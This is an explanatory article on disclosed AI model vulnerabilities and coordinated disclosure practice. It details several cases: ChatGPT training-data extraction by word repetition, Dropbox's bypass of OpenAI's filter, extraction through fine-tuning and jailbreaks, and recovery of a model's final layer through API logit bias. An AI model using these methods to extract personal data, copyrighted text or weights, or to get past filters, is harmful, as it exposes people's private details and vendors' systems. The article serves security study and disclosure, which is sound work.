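# Case histories of disclosed AI model vulnerabilities since 2022

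## What a vulnerability in an AI model is and how one gets disclosed

A vulnerability in an AI model is a flaw in the model, or in the system around it, that an attacker could exploit. Since 2022, university researchers, rival developers and ordinary users have found such flaws in chatbots, image generators and products built on them. Some got a model to reproduce passages from its training text, some worked out part of its internal parameters from outside, and some got it to help with things it normally refuses. Many told the company before they told the public. This practice comes from software security, where it has written rules and companies customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before it is made public.

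AI developers have adopted the software industry's practice of disclosing vulnerabilities more readily than its rules. In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic called for developers to warn one another of risks through a process modelled on software vulnerability disclosure, but acknowledged that it was unclear what good practice would be. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) that many developers still had no official channel for some of the most serious reports.

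### How a language model is built

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Based on the text so far, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It then adds one of the high-scoring tokens to the text and repeats the process. The model calculates the scores using fixed numbers called weights, which store what it has learned.

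Developers set the weights in two stages. During pretraining, they run the model over a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights until the model predicts each next token well. A pretrained model will continue almost any text in almost any style, and it memorizes some of its training text word for word. In alignment training, developers then use examples and human feedback to teach the model to behave as an assistant and to refuse some requests. This changes what the model tends to write far more than what it contains, and many attacks depend on getting it to write what it still contains but has been trained to withhold.

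Most companies add further safeguards around a model after training it. The most common is a safety classifier, or filter, which is a separate model or rule that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring for Claude Fable 5, in addition to safety training. A flaw can occur in any of these layers or in how they work together.

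Who holds the weights also matters. A company that hosts its model runs it on its own computers, gives users access through a website or an API (the interface by which programs send requests), and can change the whole system overnight. Other companies publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them, and can leave out every filter the developer would have put around the model. The only safeguard sure to come with the download is the model's training, and a determined user can undo even that by training it further.

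### Vulnerability, exploit, mitigation

People often use "vulnerability" and "exploit" interchangeably, and many disputes over whether a company has fixed a flaw come from this confusion. The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023 explained the difference with an old weakness of database software. A programmer builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a form, without checking it. If the visitor types part of a command where a name should go, the database runs it, which can delete a table of customers. The vulnerability is the pasting of unchecked input, and the exploit is the particular text the visitor typed.

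Suppose the site's owner now installs a firewall that drops any request containing the words of that fragment. The attack fails, but the vulnerability remains, and anyone who can phrase the command differently can still exploit it. To remove it, the programmer has to rewrite the code so that the database never treats typed text as part of a command. Both the firewall and the rewrite are mitigations, because a mitigation is any change that makes an exploit fail or take more effort, whether or not the vulnerability remains. A new exploit that works despite a mitigation is a bypass. In the ChatGPT case, the exploit was one odd prompt and the vulnerability lay in what the model had memorised, which is much harder to repair than a line of code.

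Willis (2020), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, complained that vendors too often responded to vulnerabilities by "papering over the cracks", which let attackers revive an exploit with minor changes. Engineers can usually find the root cause of a flaw in ordinary software, but one is harder to identify in a language model. A model's answers also vary between attempts, so a prompt that fails once may work on the fifth try. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that get a forbidden result, and what a company calls a fix often only lowers this rate.

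### What the attacker gains

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards exist to prevent. The attacker is usually the user, who gets help that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Kumari, in *Explained*, attributes the weakness to a conflict in training, because developers teach a model to follow instructions and also to refuse some of them. Attackers exploit this conflict by presenting a request as role-play, disguising it in odd spelling or another language, or spreading it over several turns that look harmless.

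How useful a jailbreak is depends on the range of blocked requests it unlocks. A universal jailbreak is a single method that unlocks a wide range of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Narrow jailbreaks can still have large consequences. They also report that an alleged jailbreak limited to cyberattacks led the US government to shut off access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026, days after its launch.

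Prompt injection is any text from a user or third party that a model obeys as though it came from the product's operator. It lets an attacker take control of a product that is working for someone else. A model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and the web page it is summarising as a single sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably tell which of them carry authority. An attacker can therefore put a command in a web page or email that someone else's assistant may later read. If that assistant can open files or send messages, the attacker can do the same through it.

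Models differ widely in how easily hidden instructions compromise them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a rewrite of a TechCrunch story, reports that in tests by the company Gray Swan, hidden instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's downloadable Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

Extraction gives the attacker information that the model or its host holds, either passages of training data, which may include strangers' contact details, or part of the model's weights. Whether a behaviour is a vulnerability depends partly on what the vendor, the company that runs or released the model, set out to protect. For example, many products open each conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see, and people often try to get chatbots to reveal it. Anthropic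 publishes its own system prompts and does not try to stop Claude from repeating them, so a method of revealing one is not a vulnerability.

### Where a vendor can act

A vendor that accepts a report can make a change in five places. Each leaves something as it was.

The deepest fix is retraining, in which the vendor gives the model more alignment training that includes examples of the attack, so that it learns to refuse. Because this changes the weights, it protects downloadable models as well as hosted ones, though users of a downloadable model are protected only if they download the new version. The model may well retain what it learned in pretraining, and safety training may not cover every way of framing a request, as Kumari notes.

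An input filter is quicker. It blocks prompts that resemble a known attack without changing the model. But a reworded or translated attack can get through if the filter fails to recognise it and the model still understands the request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful than the database example would suggest. They write that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

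An output classifier reads the model's answer, so disguising a harmful question is less effective. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen both questions and answers. According to the company's own report, cited by Kumari, they cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% in tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, so about one prompt in 23 still worked. The classifiers leave the model's abilities unchanged. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, and the company made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate questions.

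The vendor of a hosted model can also change the interface, for example by returning fewer logits through the API or refusing a certain kind of request. This withholds the outputs that measurement-based attacks rely on, but it doesn't change the weights or remove the memorised text, and honest customers lose the feature too.

Terms of use come last and have no technical effect. They let a vendor close accounts and threaten legal action, which may deter people who care about either. Oddly, they also burden people who mean to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, and that the legal protection companies promise security researchers may not apply, because many programmes exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for instance, separates adversarial testing of the company's models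 from ordinary security bugs and gives a different address for reporting jailbreaks.

### Coordinated disclosure and the 90 days

Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor about a vulnerability privately and publishing it after allowing time for a fix. The finder is the person or team that discovers and reports the vulnerability, and the notification window is the time between telling the vendor and publishing. Older texts use the term "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has passed reports between finders and vendors since 1988, avoids the word "responsible" because vendors call it irresponsible to publish without a patch, while finders call it irresponsible to be slow with one. Project Zero uses "coordinated" more narrowly, for arrangements in which the vendor alone picks the publication date.

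Organisations began setting disclosure deadlines because those arrangements worked badly. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported, whether or not a patch existed, except in unusual cases. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says that 45 days is already a hard deadline for a large organisation to meet, and that without a qualified body to publish, finders often feel they must go public themselves to force the vendor to act. Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019).

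Project Zero, which Google started in 2014, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. When Google (2015) extended the rule to the rest of the company, it compared its deadline with CERT/CC's 45 days, Yahoo's 90 and the 120 of ZDI, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, and called its own choice "middle-of-the-road". So the customary 90 days is a judgement about how fast software companies could fix flaws in about 2015, rather than a calculation.

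Project Zero's records show that vendors can meet its 90-day deadline. Of 154 Project Zero bugs that had been fixed, 85% were fixed within 90 days, though this figure overstates vendors' compliance because it leaves out bugs still open. A later count includes unfixed bugs and shows that by July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a patch. Vendors had fixed the other 95.5% in time, counting a 14-day grace period that Google introduced in 2015. These figures are little help in judging whether a deadline of 60 or 120 days would have served users better.

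The 90-day custom is now changing in software itself. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security analyst Himanshu Anand's argument that the custom is based on the assumptions that the finder is probably the only person who knows of the bug and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. Anand had reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. He then built an exploit from a published patch in half an hour with a language model's help.

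Project Zero drew the same conclusion in November 2026. It now publishes flaws after 90 days whether or not a fix exists, and will shorten the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others from January 2027, but only for flaws it finds in other people's software. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will "burn out and give up" under shorter deadlines. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no default deadline.

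AI researchers, including the ChatGPT team, adopted the 90-day disclosure window, but the reasoning behind it only partly applies to models. Software vendors need time for users to install a patch, while the vendor of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once. If a model's weights are downloadable, no fix reaches the copies people already have, so the window only gives the vendor time to prepare a better successor.

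Publishing an unfixed flaw also carries a different risk for AI models than for ordinary software. Project Zero defends publishing unfixed bugs by arguing that a report usually covers one link in a longer exploit chain, so an attacker still has substantial work to do. By contrast, anyone who can copy text can use a working jailbreak prompt, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to post a powerful one before the vendor has acted. Project Zero also publishes at once when a vendor declines to fix a bug, treating it from then on as an ordinary defect. Several AI developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes, so applying the same rule to jailbreaks would mean immediately publishing the flaws that are easiest to abuse.

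### The record of a case

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* starts with discovery, reporting, validation and remediation. For flaws in AI models, six entries are enough to set one case beside another:

- Found: who discovered the vulnerability, when, and in which model or product.
- Reported: when the finder told the vendor, and by what route.
- Window: the days between that report and publication, which is zero if the vendor got no notice.
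- Response: what the vendor changed, in which of the five places, and when; or that it disputed the report or stayed silent.
- Published: when the finder went public, and what the finder held back, such as the working prompts.
- What followed: bypasses, the same exploit turning up on other models, changes in policy.

The vendor's response is the hardest entry to fill in. Outsiders can take apart a software patch, but a vendor can change a hosted model without announcing it, and outsiders see only that a prompt no longer works. The vendor may have retrained the model or added a filter, or the prompt may have failed by chance. If neither the vendor nor the finder has said what changed, the entry is "unknown".

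## Training data extracted from ChatGPT

In 2023 a team of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, got ChatGPT to reproduce passages of its training data by asking it to repeat one word forever. Some of the passages contained real people's contact details. The team published the attack in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), 90 days after telling OpenAI about it. OpenAI filtered out the request, and about six weeks later engineers at another company found a way round the filter.

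The team attacked gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI sold through its API.

### Two definitions of memorization

Nasr and colleagues count a passage as memorized only if the model reproduces it word for word. They distinguish two kinds of memorization by what the person writing the prompt knows.

A model has *extractably* memorized a passage x from its training set X if someone without access to X can construct a prompt p that makes the model output x. In symbols, the output condition is Gen(p) = x, where Gen is the model's way of generating text.

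*Discoverable* memorization is memorization that someone with the training data could find. The tester splits a training passage into a beginning p and a continuation x, prompts the model with p, and checks whether its output, Gen(p), equals x.

Before 2023, the two measures gave very different results. Studies that prompted models with about 50 tokens of real training text found that many had memorized roughly 1% of their training data. Outsiders attacking GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, verified only 600 passages, or about 0.00001% of the training set. They may not have been able to write good enough prompts, or they may already have been getting plenty of training text that they could not recognize, since they had to look up outputs on Google by hand.

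Nasr and colleagues tested open models whose developers had published the training data, so a computer could check every output against it. They prompted each model with five-token snippets of Wikipedia until it had written a billion tokens. Each model produced between several hundred thousand and several million different 50-token sequences copied from its training set, so the main obstacle to extracting training data had been recognizing it in the output.

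For one of these models, GPT-Neo 6B, the researchers could also compare the two measures directly. Of 5,010 sequences that the model completed when given their true beginning, random prompting produced 1,799, just over a third. It also produced 618 that the test for discoverable memorization had missed.

Some later work uses the word "extraction" more broadly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats extraction as one of several ways to show that a model has memorized something. It describes a test that measures how likely a model is to produce the exact continuation, whereas older tests recorded only a single success or failure.

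### Why ChatGPT looked safe

When the team prompted gpt-3.5-turbo with random snippets, the model reproduced almost no training data. Of 50 million tokens, 0.02% belonged to a copied 50-token sequence, compared with 0.031% for OPT 1.3B, a small open model from Meta. The rate was at least 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a close relative that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions but not to hold conversations.

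Part of the difference comes from the chat format. ChatGPT wraps each message in a template, and the model starts writing after a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so an attacker can't make it continue directly from half a paragraph. The rest comes from alignment training. When Nasr and colleagues prompted gpt-3.5-turbo to continue a sentence about the BBC that it had memorized, it returned an apology and a statement that the information was incomplete.

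The team then tested how much chat tuning concealed the model's memorization. They took the 1,000 longest passages they knew ChatGPT could recite, gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each and asked for the rest. ChatGPT reproduced the ending exactly 3.5% of the time, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did so 75% of the time. OpenAI had probably tuned the two models on different data, so they must have memorized these passages in pretraining, and later training had removed little of that memorization. The usual test for discoverable memorization would have missed over 90% of the passages if run on ChatGPT.

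### What the repeated word did

When asked to repeat a word forever, gpt-3.5-turbo repeated it several hundred times and then began generating other text, which Nasr and colleagues call divergence. Most of the new text was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied directly from the pretraining data. With this prompt, the model emitted training text about 150 times as often as it did when prompted with random snippets, and about three times as often as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did.

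Some words worked over 100 times better than others, and only words that form a single token worked at all. With longer words, the model either kept repeating them or replied that the exercise would not be productive. The team could see the point where repetition broke down more precisely in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because OpenAI published that model's token probabilities. After 250 repetitions of a one-token word, the probability of another repetition fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. With words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% through several thousand repetitions.

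Nobody has fully explained why asking ChatGPT to repeat a word can make it recite training data. Developers join many pretraining documents with a special marker between them, and the model learns to disregard whatever came before the marker. OpenAI prevents users from typing the marker, but the team's best guess is that a long run of one token may have a similar effect. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the internal signals for the repeated tokens became similar to those for the marker that begins a document, which did not happen with ordinary text. But LLaMA 7B also stops repeating the word without then reciting training data, so the guess would at best explain why a model stops repeating.

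Making a model diverge is evidently not enough to extract its training data. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried the trick on 12 open models in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, an extended version of the first paper. All of the models diverged, but they almost never produced memorized text. LLaMA 65B did so in under 0.14% of cases, and two Pythia models did so in under 0.05%. The researchers speculate that OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo on the same text many times, which is known to increase memorization. OpenAI has not described the training.

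### Checking the output

OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team merged four public collections of web text, code and papers into a 9-terabyte substitute and indexed it for fast string searches. They counted an output as memorized if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens verbatim from this dataset. To choose that threshold, they compared the dataset with news articles written after its main components were. Any text the articles shared with it should be accidental, apart from direct quotations. Excluding those, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe.

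The test misses many memorized passages. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 on the web but only 70 in their dataset. The test may also count a few passages that the model could have produced without memorizing them, since some of the matches were alphabetical lists of countries and sequences of dates.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) raises this objection more generally, arguing that reproducing a training passage proves little unless one knows how readily the model produces comparable text it never trained on. Its clearest example is a model that copies a passage already in the prompt. The ChatGPT prompts contained only a repeated word, so the model could not have copied the passages from them, and chance is a poor explanation for the longer ones.

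The team spent about $200 on queries and extracted more than 10,000 different memorized passages. The 2025 version of the paper gives the number as 27,171. Several hundred were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, had more than 4,000. The passages included all of "The Raven", the abstract of a *Nature* paper, computer code and a Bitcoin address.

The team searched 15,000 outputs for personal data using pattern-matching rules and a language model, then checked what they found against the dataset. They report that 16.9% of the outputs (about 2,500) contained memorized personal data, such as phone numbers, addresses or birthdays. This percentage covers only outputs from the attack, not ordinary conversations. It also counts outputs rather than people. The paper refers to "dozens of individuals". The 2025 version counts only phone numbers and e-mail addresses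 and gives a figure of 9.5% of 15,309 outputs.

The team could confirm only text that also appeared in a public dataset, so its method would have classed any private or licensed text the model recited as invented. People may also object to strangers obtaining details that are already public. In autumn 2023, another team extracted the e-mail addresses of more than 30 New York Times employees from GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to the Oman Observer's *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT*.

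### How much more was there

The team's estimate of what a richer attacker could get is much weaker than their count. They started with a method that ecologists use for unseen species, the Good–Turing estimator. It puts the chance that the next find will be new at roughly

(finds seen exactly once) / (all finds so far).

Of the memorized strings, 93% appeared only once in ChatGPT's output, so many more remained to be extracted. Simulating further queries gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct memorized 50-token sequences.

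Nasr and colleagues advise against using that figure. When they tested the estimator on GPT-Neo 6B, its estimates were too low until they had collected 500 million examples, and they had less than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT. They assumed that ChatGPT would keep producing new text along the same curve as GPT-Neo 6B, which gives an estimate of hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte.

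That estimate is the source of the widely repeated claim that an attacker could extract gigabytes from ChatGPT, and it assumes that ChatGPT's yield of new text would follow another model's curve. The same paper shows that such curves can cross. Pythia 1.4B at first yields more new text than GPT-Neo 6B, then flattens and falls behind. I would trust the estimate only as far as "much more than 10,000 passages". Checking it would also have been expensive, because 200 dollars yielded several megabytes, so a gigabyte would cost tens of thousands of dollars even if the yield never dropped.

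### From July to November 2023

Milad Nasr came across the behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on a different attack. The team did not understand it until 31 July, when they compared the strange output with The Pile, a public dataset, and found long matches. They sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

In early August several other people discovered the trick independently, and at least one posted about it on Twitter, but none of them realized that the odd text was training data. Engineers at Dropbox, the file-storage company, had come close even earlier. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) reports that in April 2023 the company found that long runs of repeated characters made OpenAI's models ignore instructions and ramble. Dropbox published this in the summer as a kind of prompt injection and took the rambling for hallucination.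 So the exploit was more or less public throughout the notification window, and the team and OpenAI were keeping quiet that it revealed training data.

OpenAI responded with an input filter. The attack failed when a reporter tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, published the same week as the paper, and OpenAI did not immediately comment. On 4 January 2024, Dropbox's engineers found that the API refused prompts that repeated a single token enough times. It is not known when OpenAI turned on the filter or whether it also retrained the model.

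### Dropbox's bypass

Four days after seeing that refusal, the Dropbox engineers got past it by repeating a two-token string 2,048 times in a prompt. GPT-3.5 replied with text from a Linux utility's manual. The next day they gave GPT-4 a different two-token phrase 12,000 times, and it replied with a passage from the Book of Genesis.

Breitenbach and Wood thought the filter closely followed the 2023 paper. Nasr and colleagues had reported that only single-token words worked, and OpenAI blocked single tokens. But Nasr's team had relied on the model to do most of the repeating, whereas Dropbox put thousands of repetitions into the prompt, which may be why longer strings worked.

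Dropbox's evidence is weaker than the first team's. The four sentences it matched to the manual share 112 tokens with that text in total, but the longest match is 43 tokens, so none would have passed the 50-token test. A 43-token match is still well above the 25 tokens that the first team found could match by chance. The Genesis text was close to a 2016 edition of the English Standard Version but did not match it exactly, and the Bible is public. OpenAI nevertheless confirmed both findings as training data extraction vulnerabilities.

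Dropbox reported the multi-token repeat attacks to OpenAI on 24 January 2024. OpenAI asked for 90 days before publication, and by 29 January its filter was blocking repeated multi-token strings as well as repeated single tokens. OpenAI also began cutting off very long requests after Dropbox showed that asking GPT-4 to repeat a phrase could keep a server busy for ten minutes or more, though OpenAI did not confirm this as a bug. Dropbox published its findings on 19 March, after 55 days, with OpenAI's agreement.

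### Extraction through fine-tuning

Meanwhile, the first team had found a method that needed no repetition. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models, which means training a private copy further on their own examples. In late 2023 and early 2024, the researchers used this service to teach the models to continue a text from its opening words, as a pretrained model does, instead of replying to it. Fine-tuning cost them $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. They could fine-tune GPT-4 only through limited research access.

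Nasr and colleagues used two sets of 1,000 examples, one of random documents from The Pile and one of passages that the repetition attack had already extracted. They then gave each model 1,000 random openings from Wikipedia and measured the share of its output that belonged to a copied 50-token sequence, leaving out anything in the fine-tuning examples:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on random documents | Fine-tuned on extracted passages |
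|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 70B | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

The 16.87% figure is unrelated to the similar 16.9% figure from 2023, which is the share of outputs that contained personal data.

Fine-tuning also let the researchers target particular documents. Given the start of a passage from a published book, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 wrote the next 50 tokens correctly about 4% of the time, and GPT-4 about 6%. They also recovered parts of New York Times articles from GPT-4. GPT-3.5's output stopped after a few tokens for articles that the newspaper had cited in its lawsuit against OpenAI, apparently because of an output filter. The fine-tuned GPT-4 models did not have this filter.

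The paper gives no separate date for reporting the fine-tuning attack to OpenAI and describes no fix. According to the paper, the attack would be hard to stop without significant changes to the fine-tuning service. *Retracing the Past* (2025) proposes a similar attack, which fine-tunes a model on questions paired with wrong answers to push it back towards plain text continuation. Fine-tuning can also undo other safeguards, including refusals of harmful requests.

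### Did the filter leave the vulnerability in place?

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues warned that blocking repeated words would stop the exploit but leave the vulnerability in place, which they said included both ChatGPT's tendency to diverge and its memorization of training data.

The fine-tuning results are much better evidence for this than Dropbox's bypass. The bypass was a variation on the repetition attack, and a broader filter stopped it within days, so it mainly shows that OpenAI had made the first filter too narrow. The fine-tuning method uses no repeated tokens for a filter to catch, and at its best it produced memorized text at 5.9 times the rate of the repetition attack. Fine-tuned models also completed over 75% of a held-back set of passages that the repetition attack had extracted. The passages were still in the model, and a filter on prompts could not have removed them.

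Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released after the 2023 paper, also diverged, in 44% of 3,750 attempts. Only 0.35% of the tokens that followed were training text, but the researchers traced that text to 23 documents.

Removing memorized text from a model would require pretraining it again on different data. Deleting duplicates from the training data did little to reduce extraction in the 2023 tests. Pythia 6.9B yielded about 1.28 million distinct sequences, and a version trained on de-duplicated text yielded about 1.31 million. A filter is still worth having, because after January 2024 the published attacks no longer worked for someone with only chat access and a few dollars. An attacker needed access to fine-tuning or a new method.

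### Books from the models of 2025

In the most direct test of newer commercial models, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to get whole novels out of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more until the model refused, reached the end or used up their budget. They then measured how much of the book the output reproduced in long, nearly verbatim stretches.

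Gemini and Grok complied at once, producing 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, respectively, in a single run each. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a known jailbreak that randomly alters a request many times until one version gets through. It worked on Claude after 258 attempts, and Claude produced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and produced 4.0%, stopping at the end of the first chapter.

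Harry Potter was among the easier books to extract. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. They used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the four models by these results. All four date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

Prompting a model with the first line of a famous novel falls between the two kinds of memorization defined in 2023. The attacker supplies the true beginning of the text, as in a discoverable test, but any outsider has that line. The method can't be used to find a stranger's phone number. The harm falls on authors and possibly on vendors. In two American cases, judges found that training on books can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the plaintiffs had not shown the models reproducing their work in substantial amounts. A German court ruled against OpenAI,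 finding that both the recited text and the memorized copy inside the model can infringe copyright. That decision was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote.

The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025 and gave them 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, though the researchers do not link this to their report. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, their method still worked on some of the systems. They published in January 2026.

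## Part of a model's weights recovered through its API

In March 2024 a team from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which describes how to recover the last layer of a hosted language model by querying its ordinary paid API. They recovered the layer from two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also worked out the internal width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI kept secret. Several of them had extracted training data from ChatGPT the year before, and they again gave the vendors about 90 days' notice. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before the paper came out. A group at the University of Southern California found the same weakness independently and published it that month.

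### Copying a model or recovering its weights

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means using a model's answers to reconstruct all or part of it without access to its files. The goal may be to copy the model's behavior or to recover its weights.

An attacker can copy a model's behaviour by sending it many inputs, recording the outputs and training a second model to produce the same ones, a method called distillation. The inputs need not make sense; *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an attack that used random words. In *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), researchers imitated commercial models from OpenAI and Cohere that turn text into vectors for search, and trained one copy on both companies' models. A copy may behave much like the original, but its weights are different.

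Recovering parameters means computing the original model's actual weights. Before 2024, researchers had done this only for small, simple networks. Their methods change an input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes, which doesn't work when the input is a word. Commercial models are also far larger, and their APIs return rounded numbers. Carlini and colleagues tried to recover only the final layer, where the calculation is simplest.

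### The mathematics of the last layer

At each step, a language model turns the text so far into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector x. It then multiplies x by a matrix of weights, W, to get the logits:

z = Wx

W has h columns and one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary, so z is a list of v logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1.

The hidden size h is much smaller than the vocabulary size v. The LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192. Multiplying W by x gives a weighted sum of W's h columns, with the entries of x as the weights. So although each logit vector has v entries, all of the model's logit vectors lie in one h-dimensional subspace, much as every point on a tabletop lies in a plane although the room has three dimensions.

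An attacker who can see logits can therefore measure h. Suppose the attacker sends n different prompts and sets the logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = WX, where the columns of X are the n hidden vectors, and

rank(Q) ≤ h

The rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. It equals h if W and X both have rank h, which is very likely once n is larger than h. Only the first h prompts add new directions.

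Because computers round numbers, in practice no column of Q is an exact combination of the others. The team used singular value decomposition, which factors Q as UΣVᵀ. The entries of Σ, the singular values, measure how far the data extend in each direction, and the attacker looks for the point where they drop to nearly zero. For Pythia 1.4B, whose hidden size is 2,048, the drop came within one position of that number.

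The same calculation gives the weights W up to a linear transformation. If the attacker keeps only the h large singular values, then UΣ = WG, where G is an h-by-h matrix that the attacker doesn't know.

### A vocabulary of five tokens

Take a toy model with five tokens and h = 2. Its hidden vectors for three prompts are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3). The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table:

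| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| E | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 7 |

The logit of E for prompt 1, for example, is (−1 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 3.

In every row, the third logit is twice the first minus the second. The attacker can work out the multipliers 2 and −1 from tokens A and B alone, and use them to predict the logits of C, D and E correctly. These predictions would almost never be correct if the five logits could vary freely. Any fourth prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, so the rank is 2 and the attacker has found h.

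To get a version of W, the attacker can take the first two columns of logits, which give the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (0, 5) and (3, −1). This is W multiplied by a matrix G whose columns are the first two hidden vectors. The individual numbers differ from those in W, but the relations between tokens are the same. For example, the row for C is still the sum of the rows for A and B.

More queries would not help, because a model with this second matrix as its last layer, and earlier layers that gave (1, 0) for prompt 1 and (0, 1) for prompt 2, would produce exactly the same logits. Carlini and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity exists in real transformers, the type of network behind these language models. The normalization steps inside a transformer narrow the ambiguity to something like a rotation, which roughly halves the number of unknowns, but the team had no efficient way to use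 this.

### How the APIs gave the logits away

The team knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax probabilities, for only the five most likely tokens out of perhaps 100,000. A log-probability is the token's logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

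The API also had an option called logit bias, which let a customer add a number to the logits of chosen tokens. According to OpenAI's help page, the bias runs from −100, which usually blocks a token, to 100, which makes the model choose only that token. Developers use it, for example, to limit a model to a fixed set of answers.

OpenAI used to apply the logit bias before calculating the log-probabilities it returned, so an attacker could push chosen tokens into the top five, read their log-probabilities and subtract the known bias. One of the five places went to the model's most likely token, as a common reference, so each query gave four new logits. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave the complete logit vector for one prompt, up to a constant. To find only the hidden dimension h, the attacker needed a sample of somewhat more than h tokens instead of the whole vocabulary.

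Each option had harmless uses, and the attack was cheap because customers could combine them.

### What the team recovered

Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five OpenAI models:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
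| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The abstract's estimate of under $2,000 to recover gpt-3.5-turbo's matrix applies to the instruct model. Recovering the chat model's matrix would have cost four times as much. Finding the size of either matrix took up to 40 million queries.

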